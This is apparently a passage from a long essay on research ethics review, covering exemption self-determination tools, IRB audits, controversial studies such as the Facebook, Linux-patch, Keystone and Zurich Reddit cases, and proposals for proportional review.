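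The most useful feature is a second form, due within 30 days, in which the investigator must describe the study in writing for comparison with the answers to the closed questions. The investigator receives the exemption as soon as they submit the description, so a study can start before anyone has read it, but the university will revoke the exemption if the two forms conflict. The description can reveal details that the yes-or-no answers leave out. For example, an investigator might answer that no children will take part and then describe a survey of all first-year students, some of whom are 17.

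Iowa State could use these records to count both kinds of error. The descriptions show which exemptions were wrong. Studies that the wizard does not exempt go through a regular application, where staff may find that some were exempt. But the university calls the second form temporary and plans to scale it back or drop it once the wizard has proved accurate. It would be safer to keep checking a random sample, because investigators will keep proposing studies that the question writers did not anticipate.

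### The audit of VA boards

The wizard's developers treated the IRB's decision as correct. In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) tested how often IRBs are right. They took 313 protocols (written study plans) from 2010 and 2011 that ten VA IRBs had approved, used OHRP's flowcharts to work out what level of review each needed, and compared this with the level it got.

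| What the IRB did | Protocols | Matched the charts | Did not match | Direction of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempted it | 60 | 45 | 15 | 10 too light, 5 unclear |
| Expedited review | 113 | 106 | 7 | Unclear |
| Full board | 140 | 137 | 3 | Too heavy, since no heavier level exists |

Of the ten wrongly exempted protocols, six needed expedited review and four needed full board review. The other five mismatches among the exemptions can't have been reviewed too lightly, or they would be among the ten. Perhaps those projects weren't human-subjects research and didn't even need an exemption. Depending on how the unclear cases are classified, the IRBs reviewed between 10 and 17 protocols too lightly and between 3 and 15 too heavily.

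So the audit could detect both kinds of error, and neither was common overall. If we treat the IRBs as a trigger that either sends a protocol to review or exempts it, they sent all but ten of the 250 to 265 protocols that needed review. That is a sensitivity of about 96%, assuming the sample had a normal mix of studies. Sensitivity could be this high even though a sixth of the exemptions were wrong, because most protocols in the sample needed review.

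The audit covered only 60 exempted protocols, so the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 28%. The rate was also measured under an older version of the Common Rule. Min-Fu Tsan, who worked on the audit, told the writer Stacey Kusterbeck that the revised rule expanded the exempt categories in 2019, so some of the ten studies might qualify for exemption today. Newer terms such as "benign" could also cause mistakes that the old rule didn't.

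The VA boards had good reason to be careful. In a reporting chart issued around the same time, the VA (2010) listed incorrect exemptions of research as serious noncompliance. Yet even a reviewer who knew the rules well could misjudge a study, which makes it harder to believe that investigators would do better on their own.

The audit covers only 313 protocols that reached an IRB and were approved. Like most studies of IRBs, it therefore misses any project that a doctor decided wasn't research and never reported to the IRB.

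### One study, many boards

Another way to test IRBs is to send them all the same study. Green and colleagues designed a study to qualify for expedited review and sought approval for it at 43 VA sites (*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, 2006). Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky.

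A tool scored against those sites' decisions would agree with only ten of the 43 (23%) if it correctly chose expedited review. It would look far more accurate if it sent everything to the full board, because it would then agree with 31 (72%). McWilliams and colleagues found a similar split over a genetic study, which seven boards expedited and 24 sent to full review.

Boards can agree much more closely when they get the same paperwork. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a study in which 716 nurses at 14 hospitals recorded problems in their daily work. The coordinating centre in Texas gave every hospital a template application that the centre's own IRB had already approved. Twelve hospitals approved the study through expedited review and two sent it to the full board. One of the 12 accepted the Texas approval, so 13 boards reached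 their own decisions. Patel and colleagues emphasise how similar the decisions were and attribute much of the similarity to the templates.

The boards at all 14 hospitals agreed, but they may all have given the study more review than it needed. The nurses recorded the problems anonymously, and an anonymous survey of adults is usually exempt. Twelve of the hospitals also required signed consent forms, which would have created a list of names in a study designed to be anonymous.

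These boards disagreed far more about the level of review than about whether to exempt the study. Only one of the 88 sites in the three examples chose exemption. But two of the three studies were not plausible candidates for it, so the boards might have disagreed more about exempting a borderline survey.

These errors limit what we can conclude from the wizard's 81% agreement with the IRB. If OHRP's charts are right, a flawless tool would have matched the VA boards on 92% of the 313 protocols but on only 75% of those they exempted. The IRB may therefore have been wrong in some of its 50 or so disagreements with the wizard. Some of the 214 agreements may also be wrong, because the pilot counted it as a success when both wrongly exempted a study. AI tools that screen protocols have the same problem if developers score them against a single board's past decisions.

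The charts are a better standard than one IRB because they are the same everywhere, but OHRP's *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* (2004) warns against treating them as a substitute for the regulation. Scoring the wizard against the charts would also be partly circular, since the developers built it from them. The comparison would mainly test whether investigators had answered the wizard's questions correctly, although that is the part most in doubt.

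### Why institutions review exempt studies

In *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016) examined the policies of the 50 US institutions that received the most National Institutes of Health funding. They found that exempt studies often go through the same process as non-exempt studies, which uses up the time of IRB members and staff. They call this "over-compliance".

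Their method could detect only over-referral. A policy can show that a university demands steps the regulation doesn't, but finding a study that should have been referred and wasn't requires that study's file. Policies also don't show how many studies went through the extra steps or how long these took. Many institutions had no clear policy on exempt research, and Loe and colleagues acknowledge that one of their counts may be too high as a result.

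The VA audit found little excessive review, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the other study, because the two measured different things. Hall and colleagues asked whether each protocol got the right level of review. If staff correctly labelled a protocol exempt, it counted as a match even if the investigator had filled in a long application and waited weeks for the decision.

Some over-compliance is useful. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research*, for example, explains that only IRB personnel can decide that a study is exempt. The regulation doesn't require this, but a quick check by someone other than the investigator can catch mistakes. Christine DeLussey, who supervises IRB operations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, estimates that about 10% of the studies submitted there as exempt don't qualify. Most of these are reviews of patients' charts. DeLussey told Melinda Young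 that investigators generally want the lowest level of oversight. But *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* reports that DeLussey has also seen investigators apply for expedited review when their studies could have been exempt, so some of them don't know the rules.

If an error rate of one in ten is typical, a short check of every exemption seems worthwhile for studies that use sensitive records. That rate is a weak argument for fully reviewing a study after staff have confirmed that it is exempt.

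Institutions have more to fear from a wrong exemption than from an unnecessary review. Patel and colleagues describe a project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan hospitals, which the Johns Hopkins IRB had exempted. After the results were published, OHRP objected that the project should have had full IRB approval and patients' consent. An IRB that spends three weeks reviewing a harmless survey does not risk that kind of objection. Adrienne Bonilla, who oversees research compliance at the University at Albany, told Young that worries about liability keep institutions from using all the flexibility in the revised rule. Albany, where nearly all research is social, behavioural or educational, tries to use as much of that flexibility as it can.

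### Wisconsin lets project leaders decide

The University of Wisconsin–Madison went further with quality improvement projects, which aim to improve local care and usually fall outside the definition of research. Its health sciences IRB received so many requests to confirm that a project wasn't research that handling them was a full-time job for one reviewer. Most of the answers were obvious, and many of the people asking had never used the IRB's electronic system.

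According to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017), staff turned a comparison chart and the questions they normally asked by phone or in person into a decision tree. They discussed it several times with the university's lawyers, and the IRB released it in 2013. Project leaders could then certify for themselves that their work was quality improvement, and bring complicated projects to the IRB office. Formal submissions fell by 30% in the first year and another 30% in the second, or by about half in total if the second fall was 30% of what remained. Staff spent the time they saved on exemptions and expedited reviews.

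A few people misread the questions and certified research as quality improvement. Another office stopped them and sent them back to the IRB, whose staff then found and improved the question that had caused the confusion.

This is a sensible way to improve a form, but it finds only the mistakes that another office notices. The figures come from the IRB's own staff, who didn't describe an audit of the certified projects. In 22% of the studies in the wizard pilot, investigators seemed to have trouble with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects", and Wisconsin's tool depends on the definition of "research". Wisconsin's questions may be clearer, or its projects simpler, but more project leaders may also be misreading the questions than the IRB knows.

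Some project leaders have a reason to err in the other direction and go to the IRB even when the tool would let them skip it. Patel and colleagues point out that many journals won't publish original data from a project without IRB approval, and the Wisconsin IRB had been reviewing some projects in case their leaders later wanted to publish. The University of Vermont's *Research Not Requiring IRB Review* (2022) describes a similar tool, which researchers can use to decide for themselves whether a project is research.

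### Should investigators decide for themselves?

The strongest argument for self-determination is that it saves time. The form takes fifteen minutes, much less than most investigators spend on an IRB application, and Wisconsin's tool gave IRB staff more time for other reviews. But an exemption tool would save less time than it first appears, because the wizard sent half of its studies to the IRB, and the revised version excludes more.

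A form also always gives the same result for the same answers. The 43 sites in Green and colleagues' study were far from that consistent. But two investigators may answer differently about the same study, especially when a question depends on a term like "human subjects". The inconsistency then remains, and it is harder to see because nobody compares the answers.

HHS advises against letting investigators decide alone because of conflicts of interest, but none of these studies measured the effect of such conflicts. Investigators in the pilot had nothing to gain from a favourable answer, and although those in Wisconsin did, nobody reported checking a sample of their answers. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* describe a compromise, in which investigators use a form to find out whether a study probably qualifies but can't start until staff confirm it. Requiring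 confirmation removes most of the danger of letting investigators decide, but also much of the time it saves.

A better compromise would depend on the study. An investigator can reliably report that a survey of adults will collect no names, so a form could exempt that study at once. If a study keeps names, or if it is unclear whether the project is research, someone other than the investigator should look at it. The institution would audit a random sample of the studies the form exempted. If 5% of the exemptions were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, so the audit needn't be large.

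The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, recommended in 2023 that HHS look for ways to measure how well IRBs protect people. Its suggestions included mock protocols and audits by other IRBs. According to an HHS summary, no validated measures exist yet. Sending the same 50 mock protocols to IRBs and to investigators using a form would show how often each group wrongly exempts a study and how often it sends one to review needlessly. It wouldn't show what investigators do when their own study is waiting to start, so the audits would also be needed.

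## What goes wrong when a research category is applied correctly?

An audit like the one of VA boards counts a decision as wrong only if it departs from the rule, so it can't detect cases where the rule itself gives the wrong result. Two well-documented experiments, one on Facebook users and one on Linux developers, went without full review under readings of the rules that were at least defensible, and both caused an outcry. There was another outcry when regulators ruled that a programme that reduced hospital infections had needed review.

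### Facebook: two institutions, neither obliged to review

For one week in early 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 randomly selected users. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that users' own posts then shifted slightly in the same direction as their feeds.

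The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, a private company running the experiment for its own purposes. But Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University and Jamie Guillory had been a doctoral student there, so Cornell's IRB had to decide whether the university was "engaged" in the research. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects the statements that followed. Cornell said that its two researchers had joined initial discussions, analysed results and helped write the paper, but never had access to users' data. The IRB concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research, so no review was required.

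Whether that was correct depends on what the two researchers did. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, which sounds like more than initial discussions. But under OHRP's guidance, an institution is engaged mainly when its staff deal with subjects, obtain identifiable information about them or obtain their consent. A university may therefore not be engaged even if its professor helped design an experiment that a company then ran.

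The journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, had its own rule that an author's IRB must approve research on people. Cornell's IRB had decided that there was nothing for it to review, so it had not approved the experiment. But Susan Fiske, the paper's editor, told reporters that the authors had Cornell's approval on the grounds that they were using a "pre-existing dataset". Fiske had chaired an IRB for a decade and decided that the journal should not second-guess Cornell's.

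Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer (2022), in *No Humans Here*, warn that researchers and reviewers often treat a finding that a project is exempt, or isn't human-subjects research, as ethical clearance. The finding provides no information about whether the project is ethical.

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics complained mainly that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside party had meaningfully reviewed the study. The paper described acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal published an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch reproduces, but did not retract the paper.

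An IRB might well have approved the experiment without requiring consent, since the risk to each user was small. It could also have asked Facebook to leave out teenagers or to tell users afterwards, but nobody outside the company had to consider either step.

### Linux: a study of a process, carried out on people

Linux is the free software at the core of most web servers and Android phones. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, and developers known as maintainers check it before accepting it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent four patches to test whether an attacker could hide a security flaw in what looked like a small repair. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that one patch was valid and that the maintainers' review stopped all four.

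Whether the study counted as human-subjects research depended on the definition of a human subject as someone "about whom" an investigator collects information. The researchers explained online that they were studying the patching process, not individuals, and had collected no personal information. They therefore hadn't gone to the IRB before the experiment. Edge (2021) reports in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that they did so after people who had seen their paper's abstract complained, and that Lu's web page later included the statement "IRB exempt was issued".

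On this reading, a maintainer is like the pharmacist whom an investigator asks about the shop's prescriptions. But the study also recorded how maintainers responded to a planted flaw, which is arguably information about them, obtained by deception. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories treated the developers as human subjects without hesitation in their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. The definition supports either reading, so this is a less clear example of a correctly applied category than the Facebook case. In *Experimentation on humans without their consent is unacceptable*, David A. Wheeler (2021) objected that an IRB can't protect anyone if it sees the experiment only afterwards, a complaint that holds on both readings.

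The dispute became public in April 2021, when the same research group sent more poor-quality patches from a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, told them that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on". He prepared to remove 190 earlier changes from the university and listed 68 more to check by hand. The university maintains that its researchers submitted all of those changes in good faith. Another maintainer, Guenter Roeck, said he would now be less willing to accept small fixes from strangers.

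Much of this harm lay outside what an IRB looks for, because the Common Rule concerns risks to research subjects. In a full review, the IRB might have considered the maintainers' wasted hours, but it would have had no obvious basis for considering a newcomer whose honest patch is now received less warmly, or the users of a kernel that might have contained a planted flaw.

In their apology, quoted in Greg KH's *Re: An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they didn't ask permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the bad patches. IRBs deal with the same difficulty whenever a psychologist proposes to deceive volunteers. A reviewer could have suggested getting permission from one or two senior maintainers, who would keep the secret and block the patches. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper, which a leading computer security conference had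 already accepted.

### Keystone: a review that regulators required

Bacteria can enter a patient's blood through a catheter in a large vein. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led the Michigan project mentioned earlier, in which 103 intensive care units used a five-step checklist to prevent these infections. One step was washing hands before inserting the catheter. Foubister notes that Pronovost submitted the project to the Hopkins IRB before it began. The IRB exempted it. The infection rate fell sharply, but after the results appeared in 2006, someone complained to OHRP.

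In a July 2007 HHS letter, OHRP found that the IRB had made a plain mistake of the kind described earlier. The IRB had used the exemption for existing records, but it received the application in September 2003 and the hospitals did not start collecting their data until March 2004. Hopkins also argued more broadly that the Michigan hospitals were improving care, not doing research.

OHRP answered that a project can be both. The IRB application set out hypotheses and aimed to evaluate the programme's effect on infections and deaths. The grant application had the box for human-subjects research ticked, and the published paper called the checklist a "study intervention". Pronovost and colleagues plainly meant to produce knowledge that other hospitals could use, so OHRP's reading of the definition is hard to fault. OHRP counted patients and staff as subjects and found that Hopkins had failed to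 ensure their informed consent.

The regulators also pointed out a problem that didn't depend on paperwork, which was that nobody had previously proved that the intervention reduced these infections. Their January 2008 statement is quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*. An unproven programme can fail or do harm, so someone outside the project should look at it first.

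HHS recorded in November 2007 that Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project. The suspension in Michigan covered data collection and staff surveys, so the wards could presumably keep using the checklist. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, told American Medical News (2008) that the impact on efforts to improve care was "huge". A society of hospital physicians feared the ruling would discourage such projects nationwide, according to The Hospitalist's *SHM challenge OHRPs checklist ruling*.

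OHRP closed the case in February 2008. In a letter to the Michigan hospital association, OHRP (2008) wrote that the original research would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. Its acting director, Ivor Pritchard, said the regulations offered "great flexibility and should not have inhibited this activity" (statement forwarded by Defino, 2008, in *OHRP CONCLUDES CASE REGARDING JOHNS HOPKINS UNIVERSITY RESEARCH ON HOSPITAL INFECTIONS*). Pronovost resubmitted the protocol for expedited review. "We checked a different box, and it was quickly approved," he recalled in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*.

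Both sides can use that remark. If the correct review takes so little work, requiring it is not much of a burden. But a review that approves the same project once a different box is ticked has probably not protected many patients. It might have protected the staff more, because the programme included a system for reporting errors, and a reviewer could have asked who would see a nurse's report.

OHRP let the hospitals continue without IRB approval because they were now using the checklist solely to care for patients. They were using the same checklist with the same kinds of patients and catheters, and only the purpose had changed. If a hospital had introduced the untested checklist in 2003 and measured nothing, it would never have needed IRB review, even though its patients would have faced the same risk.

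### Zurich: the committee saw it

Some studies go wrong even after an ethics committee has reviewed them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted these without disclosing the use of AI, which broke the forum's rules. Some accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To tailor some of the comments, the researchers used a second AI model to guess a user's age, sex, politics and other traits from earlier posts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and made it public in April 2025.

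A faculty ethics committee had considered the project a year earlier. According to the university, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its opinion was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling participants or following the forum's rule on AI. The moderators reported that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

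Judged only by whether it referred the case, the trigger succeeded here. The committee identified the main problems in advance, but it couldn't stop the project, and nobody seems to have checked whether the researchers had taken its advice. A US IRB could have refused approval, and the researchers would have needed its approval before changing their method. After the outcry, the university warned the lead researcher, the team decided not to publish, and the committee planned stricter reviews that would include contacting online communities beforehand.

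### Harms that an IRB should not count

Even a binding review excludes some harms by design. Under the Common Rule, an IRB weighing a study's risks should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation's example is an effect on public policy. Suppose the sociologist's survey finds that heavy drug users rarely keep a job, and a legislator uses the finding to cut their benefits. The IRB may require secure storage for the answers, but it should not count the benefit cut as a risk of the study.

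One reason for the exclusion is that review boards are bad at predicting how research findings will be used. A board can estimate how a leaked answer might affect a respondent, but it has no special insight into how a legislature will use a finding in ten years. The legislators will also be responsible for what they do with it.

The stronger reason is that members might block research whose conclusions they dislike. In 1985, the psychologists Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin reported sending invented proposals to 157 university committees. The proposals described identical treatment of subjects but differed in political sensitivity. Committees were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive ones, most often citing the possible political impact of the findings. The exclusion was already in force and evidently didn't prevent these rejections, but committees would probably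 have rejected more of the sensitive proposals if they had been explicitly allowed to consider politics.

However, the exclusion is one-sided. The same paragraph of the regulation has IRBs weigh risks against "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result", so they can count the good a study's findings may eventually do but not the harm. The exclusion also matters most where the risk to subjects is lowest. For example, a project that trains software on public photographs to guess people's sexual orientation might not count as human-subjects research at all, and its main danger is how a government could use the software.

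### Stanford's review of risks to society

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to consider the harms that IRBs leave out. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues attached the review to a grant programme in artificial intelligence and described its first year in 2021.

1. Along with the grant proposal, researchers write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society or to groups within it, and what they will do about them.
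2. The grant programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits.
3. A panel of faculty from fields including medicine, philosophy, political science and computer science reads the statements for those proposals.
4. If the panel is not satisfied, it sends comments or meets the researchers, who revise their plans.
5. The university releases the money once the process is complete.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small seed grants. It asked ten of those 35 teams for at least one more round and eventually supported all of them. The problems it raised most often included harm to minority groups, misuse of the technology and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, every researcher who replied was willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design.

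With so few replies, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. It also reflects what researchers felt, and people may be generous about a process that has just released their funding. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review, so nobody knows whether the review prevented any harm. Still, the design avoids one weakness of exemptions, because fitting a category does not excuse a proposal from review. It also limits the danger that Ceci and colleagues found, because the panel mainly asks for changes, and does so after the funder has judged the science.

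### Three ways to repair a category

An institution that discovers a bad category can rewrite it, add another review, or add a catch-all clause for concerns not on the list. Each fix would have helped in only some of these cases.

| Case | Rewritten category | Second review tied to funding | Catch-all clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Only if the rule also bound private companies | No, the company ran the experiment itself | Only if it bound the company |
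| Linux | Yes, if "human subject" clearly included people whose work a study tests | Yes, if the funder required it | Only if someone raised a concern in time |
| Keystone | Yes, by exempting low-risk improvement projects | No, it would add to the reviews | No, it can only add cases |
| Zurich | No, a committee saw the project | Possibly, by withholding money until the plan changed | No, a committee saw the project |

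Of the three, only rewriting can reduce over-referral, but the new category can also go out of date. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes guidelines that many laboratories follow voluntarily. In 2021 it divided embryo models, which are grown from stem cells and resemble early embryos, into two kinds. Research on "integrated" models, which include the supporting tissues an embryo needs and might develop further, required specialised scientific and ethical review. Researchers working with "non-integrated" models, which lack some of those tissues, usually only had to report the work.

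The society dropped the distinction in 2025, after four years. As researchers built more varied and more complete models, it had become harder to say which category a model belonged to, and a model that lacked some tissues could still develop features that raised ethical concerns. Every three-dimensional human embryo model now needs a clear scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. The society kept its ban on transferring a model into a uterus and also banned growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive.

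A society that follows one field closely and issues voluntary guidelines can make such changes quickly, whereas the US government took 26 years to make its first major revision to the 1991 Common Rule. The ISSCR also solved its problem by broadening the category, so some simple models that researchers once only reported now need oversight. That added burden is reasonable if the oversight is light.

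A second review can look at harms that the first one excludes, as Stanford's does, without a change to federal law, but its timing matters. After the Linux case, the security conference announced an ethics review board for its 2022 meeting and promised clearer instructions on human-subjects research (IEEE S&P, 2021). A conference board can refuse a paper, and that possibility may make researchers more careful, but the experiment is usually over by the time the board reads the submission. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, name another controversial security paper, Encore, whose measurements of internet censorship raised fears for users in repressive countries. Refusing to publish such a paper can't undo the risk to people whose computers have already taken part.

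A catch-all clause can send a case that nobody foresaw to review. The Common Rule already has a weak one, which lets the head of a federal agency apply the rule to research it would not otherwise cover. The clause covers only research that the agency conducts, supports or regulates, and the agency head has to hear about the project first. A university could adopt a broader version that sends any study raising a serious ethical concern to a reviewer, even if the study is exempt or falls outside the definition of research.

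Such a clause would achieve little if only the investigator could use it. Wu and Lu didn't think they were studying people, so they would have had no reason to refer themselves. The people who objected were outsiders who had seen an abstract. But opening the clause to outsiders also carries a risk. In the Keystone case, Pronovost believes that a single letter from a "concerned citizen", who had also written to OHRP about other studies, set off the whole investigation. A university could allow anyone to raise a concern, have one reviewer screen it quickly, and let the study continue in the meantime unless that reviewer saw a risk of serious harm.

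## Do checklists help when someone must first notice the ethical problem?

A trigger based on a recorded fact works even if nobody notices a problem, but an escalation checklist may not. The answers to its questions decide whether a project or patient goes to reviewers, and some of those questions need the judgement that the reviewers were supposed to supply. Whether a survey records names is a fact, but people may well disagree about whether the survey could cause distress. Someone who has never thought about how a rape survivor might react to a question can honestly answer that the survey could not cause distress.

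An auditor can catch a wrong answer about names by looking at the questionnaire, but a wrong answer about distress is harder to catch because the person filling in the form may believe it.

### One funder's form, item by item

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding programme, has applicants complete a table of ethics issues. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains the table, which covers embryos, human participants, personal data, animals and artificial intelligence, among other subjects. An applicant who answers yes to any item must describe the issue and how the project will deal with it.

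| What the applicant needs | Items | Where an honest applicant could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact about the plan | Are there human participants? Are they volunteers, patients or children? Will the project collect biological samples? | Forgetting that some first-year students are 17 |
| A legal or technical definition | Is it a clinical trial, or a "low-intervention" one? Does it use invasive techniques? | Not knowing the regulation |
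| A judgement | Are participants "potentially vulnerable"? Are any unable to give informed consent? | Not seeing what could make these people vulnerable |

Most of the items are questions of fact. The one about vulnerability is the hardest to answer, and the guide helps by naming groups such as immigrants, sex workers and people who face discrimination. The list doesn't include nurses, so the sociologist who wants to survey nurses about their mistakes could answer no, even though the survey could put the nurses' jobs at risk.

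None of the table's items on human participants mentions distress. The guide's text lists sensitive topics that might cause stress, anxiety or humiliation among the activities that carry more than minimal risk. An applicant who fills in the table without reading the guide won't see that list.

Answering yes also creates work. An applicant who reports vulnerable participants must describe the type of vulnerability, the recruitment and consent procedures, and the protections against coercion. The self-assessment then becomes part of the grant agreement and can create binding obligations. Applicants who are unsure therefore have some reason to answer no.

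An applicant's mistaken "no" matters less when the form isn't the final check. Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's *Ethics Review* explains that a panel of experts screens proposals for ethical issues during the evaluation, and another panel examines the ones that raise any. Projects using human embryonic stem cells always get the fuller assessment. But the screeners rely on the information in the proposal, so they can correct a mistaken "no" only if something in the proposal makes them suspicious.

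The Commission advises applicants to consult colleagues with ethics expertise first, which is easy at a university with an ethics office but harder at a small company. Small companies fill in such tables too. Eurostars, a Horizon Europe co-funded programme for innovative smaller firms, has its own guide, Eureka's *How to perform your Ethics Self-Assessment* (2026).

### Hunter's objection to light-touch review

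In the mid-2000s the NHS planned to spare harmless studies a full committee review. A coordinator would read each application and, if it seemed free of serious ethical issues, pass it to a senior coordinator for a second check. A national research ethics adviser would then approve it if it still looked harmless. If any of them saw a material concern, the application would go to a committee. Some types of study, such as clinical trials, would go there automatically.

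David Hunter, in *Proportional ethical review and the identification of ethical issues* (2007), argued that proportional review depends on someone finding the ethical issues before the review that is meant to find them. Hunter, who sat on two ethics committees, doubted that one adviser could know enough about every research method to predict the risks. Hunter also described reading applications that seemed uncontroversial until another member pointed out a serious problem at the meeting. People notice different things depending on their background and moral outlook, so someone who cares most about harm may overlook a weak consent form.

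Hunter added a mathematical argument, the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and members decide independently, a majority vote is more reliable than a single member's decision and becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each member is right 75% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time in a group of three and 97% in a group of 11.

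This is the weakest part of the case, because one person can notice a problem that the majority misses. In Hunter's example, only one member sees the problem, so a vote before the discussion would have approved the study. Suppose each reader has a 40% chance of spotting a problem. A majority of 11 readers would spot it only 25% of the time, but at least one of the 11 would spot it 99.6% of the time. With three readers, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The NHS plan likewise let any one of its three officials send an application to a committee.

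Letting any reader refer a study also increases false alarms. If each reader wrongly suspects 10% of harmless studies, three readers will together refer 27% of them and 11 will refer 69%. A committee can talk its members out of a mistaken worry, which may be as valuable as having more readers.

The calculation also assumes that readers miss problems independently. Three officials with the same training will tend to miss the same ones, and the third may read less carefully knowing that two colleagues have already found nothing. Hunter's point about different backgrounds therefore holds without the theorem. It applies more strongly to self-assessment, where the decision rests with one person, who has one background and wants the study to start. An AI model deciding which requests need a human would face the same difficulty.

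### Noticing a problem and resolving it

One reply to Hunter is that noticing that something may be wrong takes less skill than working out what it is and what to do about it. None of the 15 English committees that read the same application was ready to approve it, though they often raised different objections, which supports this reply. But committees are practised at noticing problems, and the application did not look harmless, unlike the studies Hunter was worried about.

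Checklists can help by replacing judgement with checkable facts in common cases. The UK's *No Material Ethical Issues Tool* lists types of application that always need a full committee meeting, including research in prisons, trials of medicines, research with adults who lack mental capacity, and studies that could expose participants to extra radiation. A clerk could apply most of that list. Someone decided in advance that prison research needs careful review, so the person reading the application only has to notice that the study takes place in a prison.

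Facts like these are much better reasons to send a study to review than to excuse it. A study in a prison probably needs a committee, but the absence of prisoners, radiation and trial drugs didn't make the Linux experiment harmless.

It is also hard to choose facts that reliably indicate an ethical problem. *Ethics review of research*, a paper in the same journal as Hunter's, considers two meanings for a "material" ethical issue: the degree of risk and how physically invasive the research is. Invasiveness is easier to check, but that test would miss a questionnaire about sexual assault. Degree of risk would cover the questionnaire, but assessing it brings back the need for judgement.

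The UK went ahead with light-touch review, but had committee members make the decision. According to *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews*, three members with at least six months' experience review eligible studies remotely, which has cut review times for those studies by a third. Hunter had written that light-touch review finds more problems the more closely it resembles a full committee, and three committee members resemble one more closely than a chain of officials does.

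Hunter concluded that a full committee should review every study on human subjects. Hunter wrote that it would be hard to tell a harmed participant that they were harmed for the sake of an efficient system. But a committee that reads every harmless questionnaire has less time for risky trials, and a participant harmed in one of those trials could also blame the review system.

### What applicants overlook

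Applicants often misjudge how much review they need, even with published criteria. When the UK's Health Research Authority announced its *Proportionate Review toolkit*, it said that many applications submitted for light-touch review don't meet the criteria and have to move to a full committee, though it gave no figure. Most of these mistakes are probably honest, because the transfer delays the study and applicants gain nothing from choosing the wrong route. The authority's remedy is a set of questions that takes no more than five minutes to answer.

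The wording of such questions matters. AHRECS's *Smarter proportional research ethics review*, from a consultancy that designs these systems, advises against relying on questions like "Is this a low risk research project?" It recommends more specific questions with probing follow-ups and links to guidance. "Could this cause distress?" has the same fault as the low-risk question. An applicant would probably do better with a list that asks whether the survey covers bereavement, abuse, suicide, or a mistake the respondent made. A list doesn't require the applicant to imagine a stranger's reaction, though it will miss some topics, as the revised exemption wizard missed mistakes at work.

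McLinton, Menz and colleagues collected all 4,195 comments that 16 ethics reviewers at one institution made on 197 "low-risk" protocols during 2019, about 21 per protocol (*Journal of Academic Ethics*). The reviewers kept raising similar points, which suggested to McLinton and colleagues that applicants were unaware of common issues and that the studies didn't pose new or unsolvable ones. If that's right, better guidance would prevent many of the comments.

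The total doesn't show how often the "low-risk" label was wrong, because a reviewer can make 21 comments about a harmless study, and an unclear sentence in a consent form counts the same as a danger nobody had considered. To measure what applicants overlook, researchers would need to compare the issues each applicant flagged with the issues independent reviewers found. Horizon Europe's procedure should produce both lists, since applicants complete the table and experts then screen the proposal. The Commission could count the issues that only the experts raised and check whether more of them came from the judgement items than from the factual ones. The count would still leave out anything that neither the applicant nor the experts noticed.

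### Ghent: an alert that any nurse could use

Hospitals can also use people's concern about a case as the trigger for review. Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues (2024), in *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*, tested a version of this at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium. Doctors and nurses could anonymously place an alert in the electronic record of any patient they thought was receiving excessive treatment. The alert was for treatment that no longer fitted the patient's expected survival or quality of life, or that seemed to go against the wishes of the patient or relatives. The researchers counted a patient as potentially receiving excessive treatment if at least two clinicians thought so.

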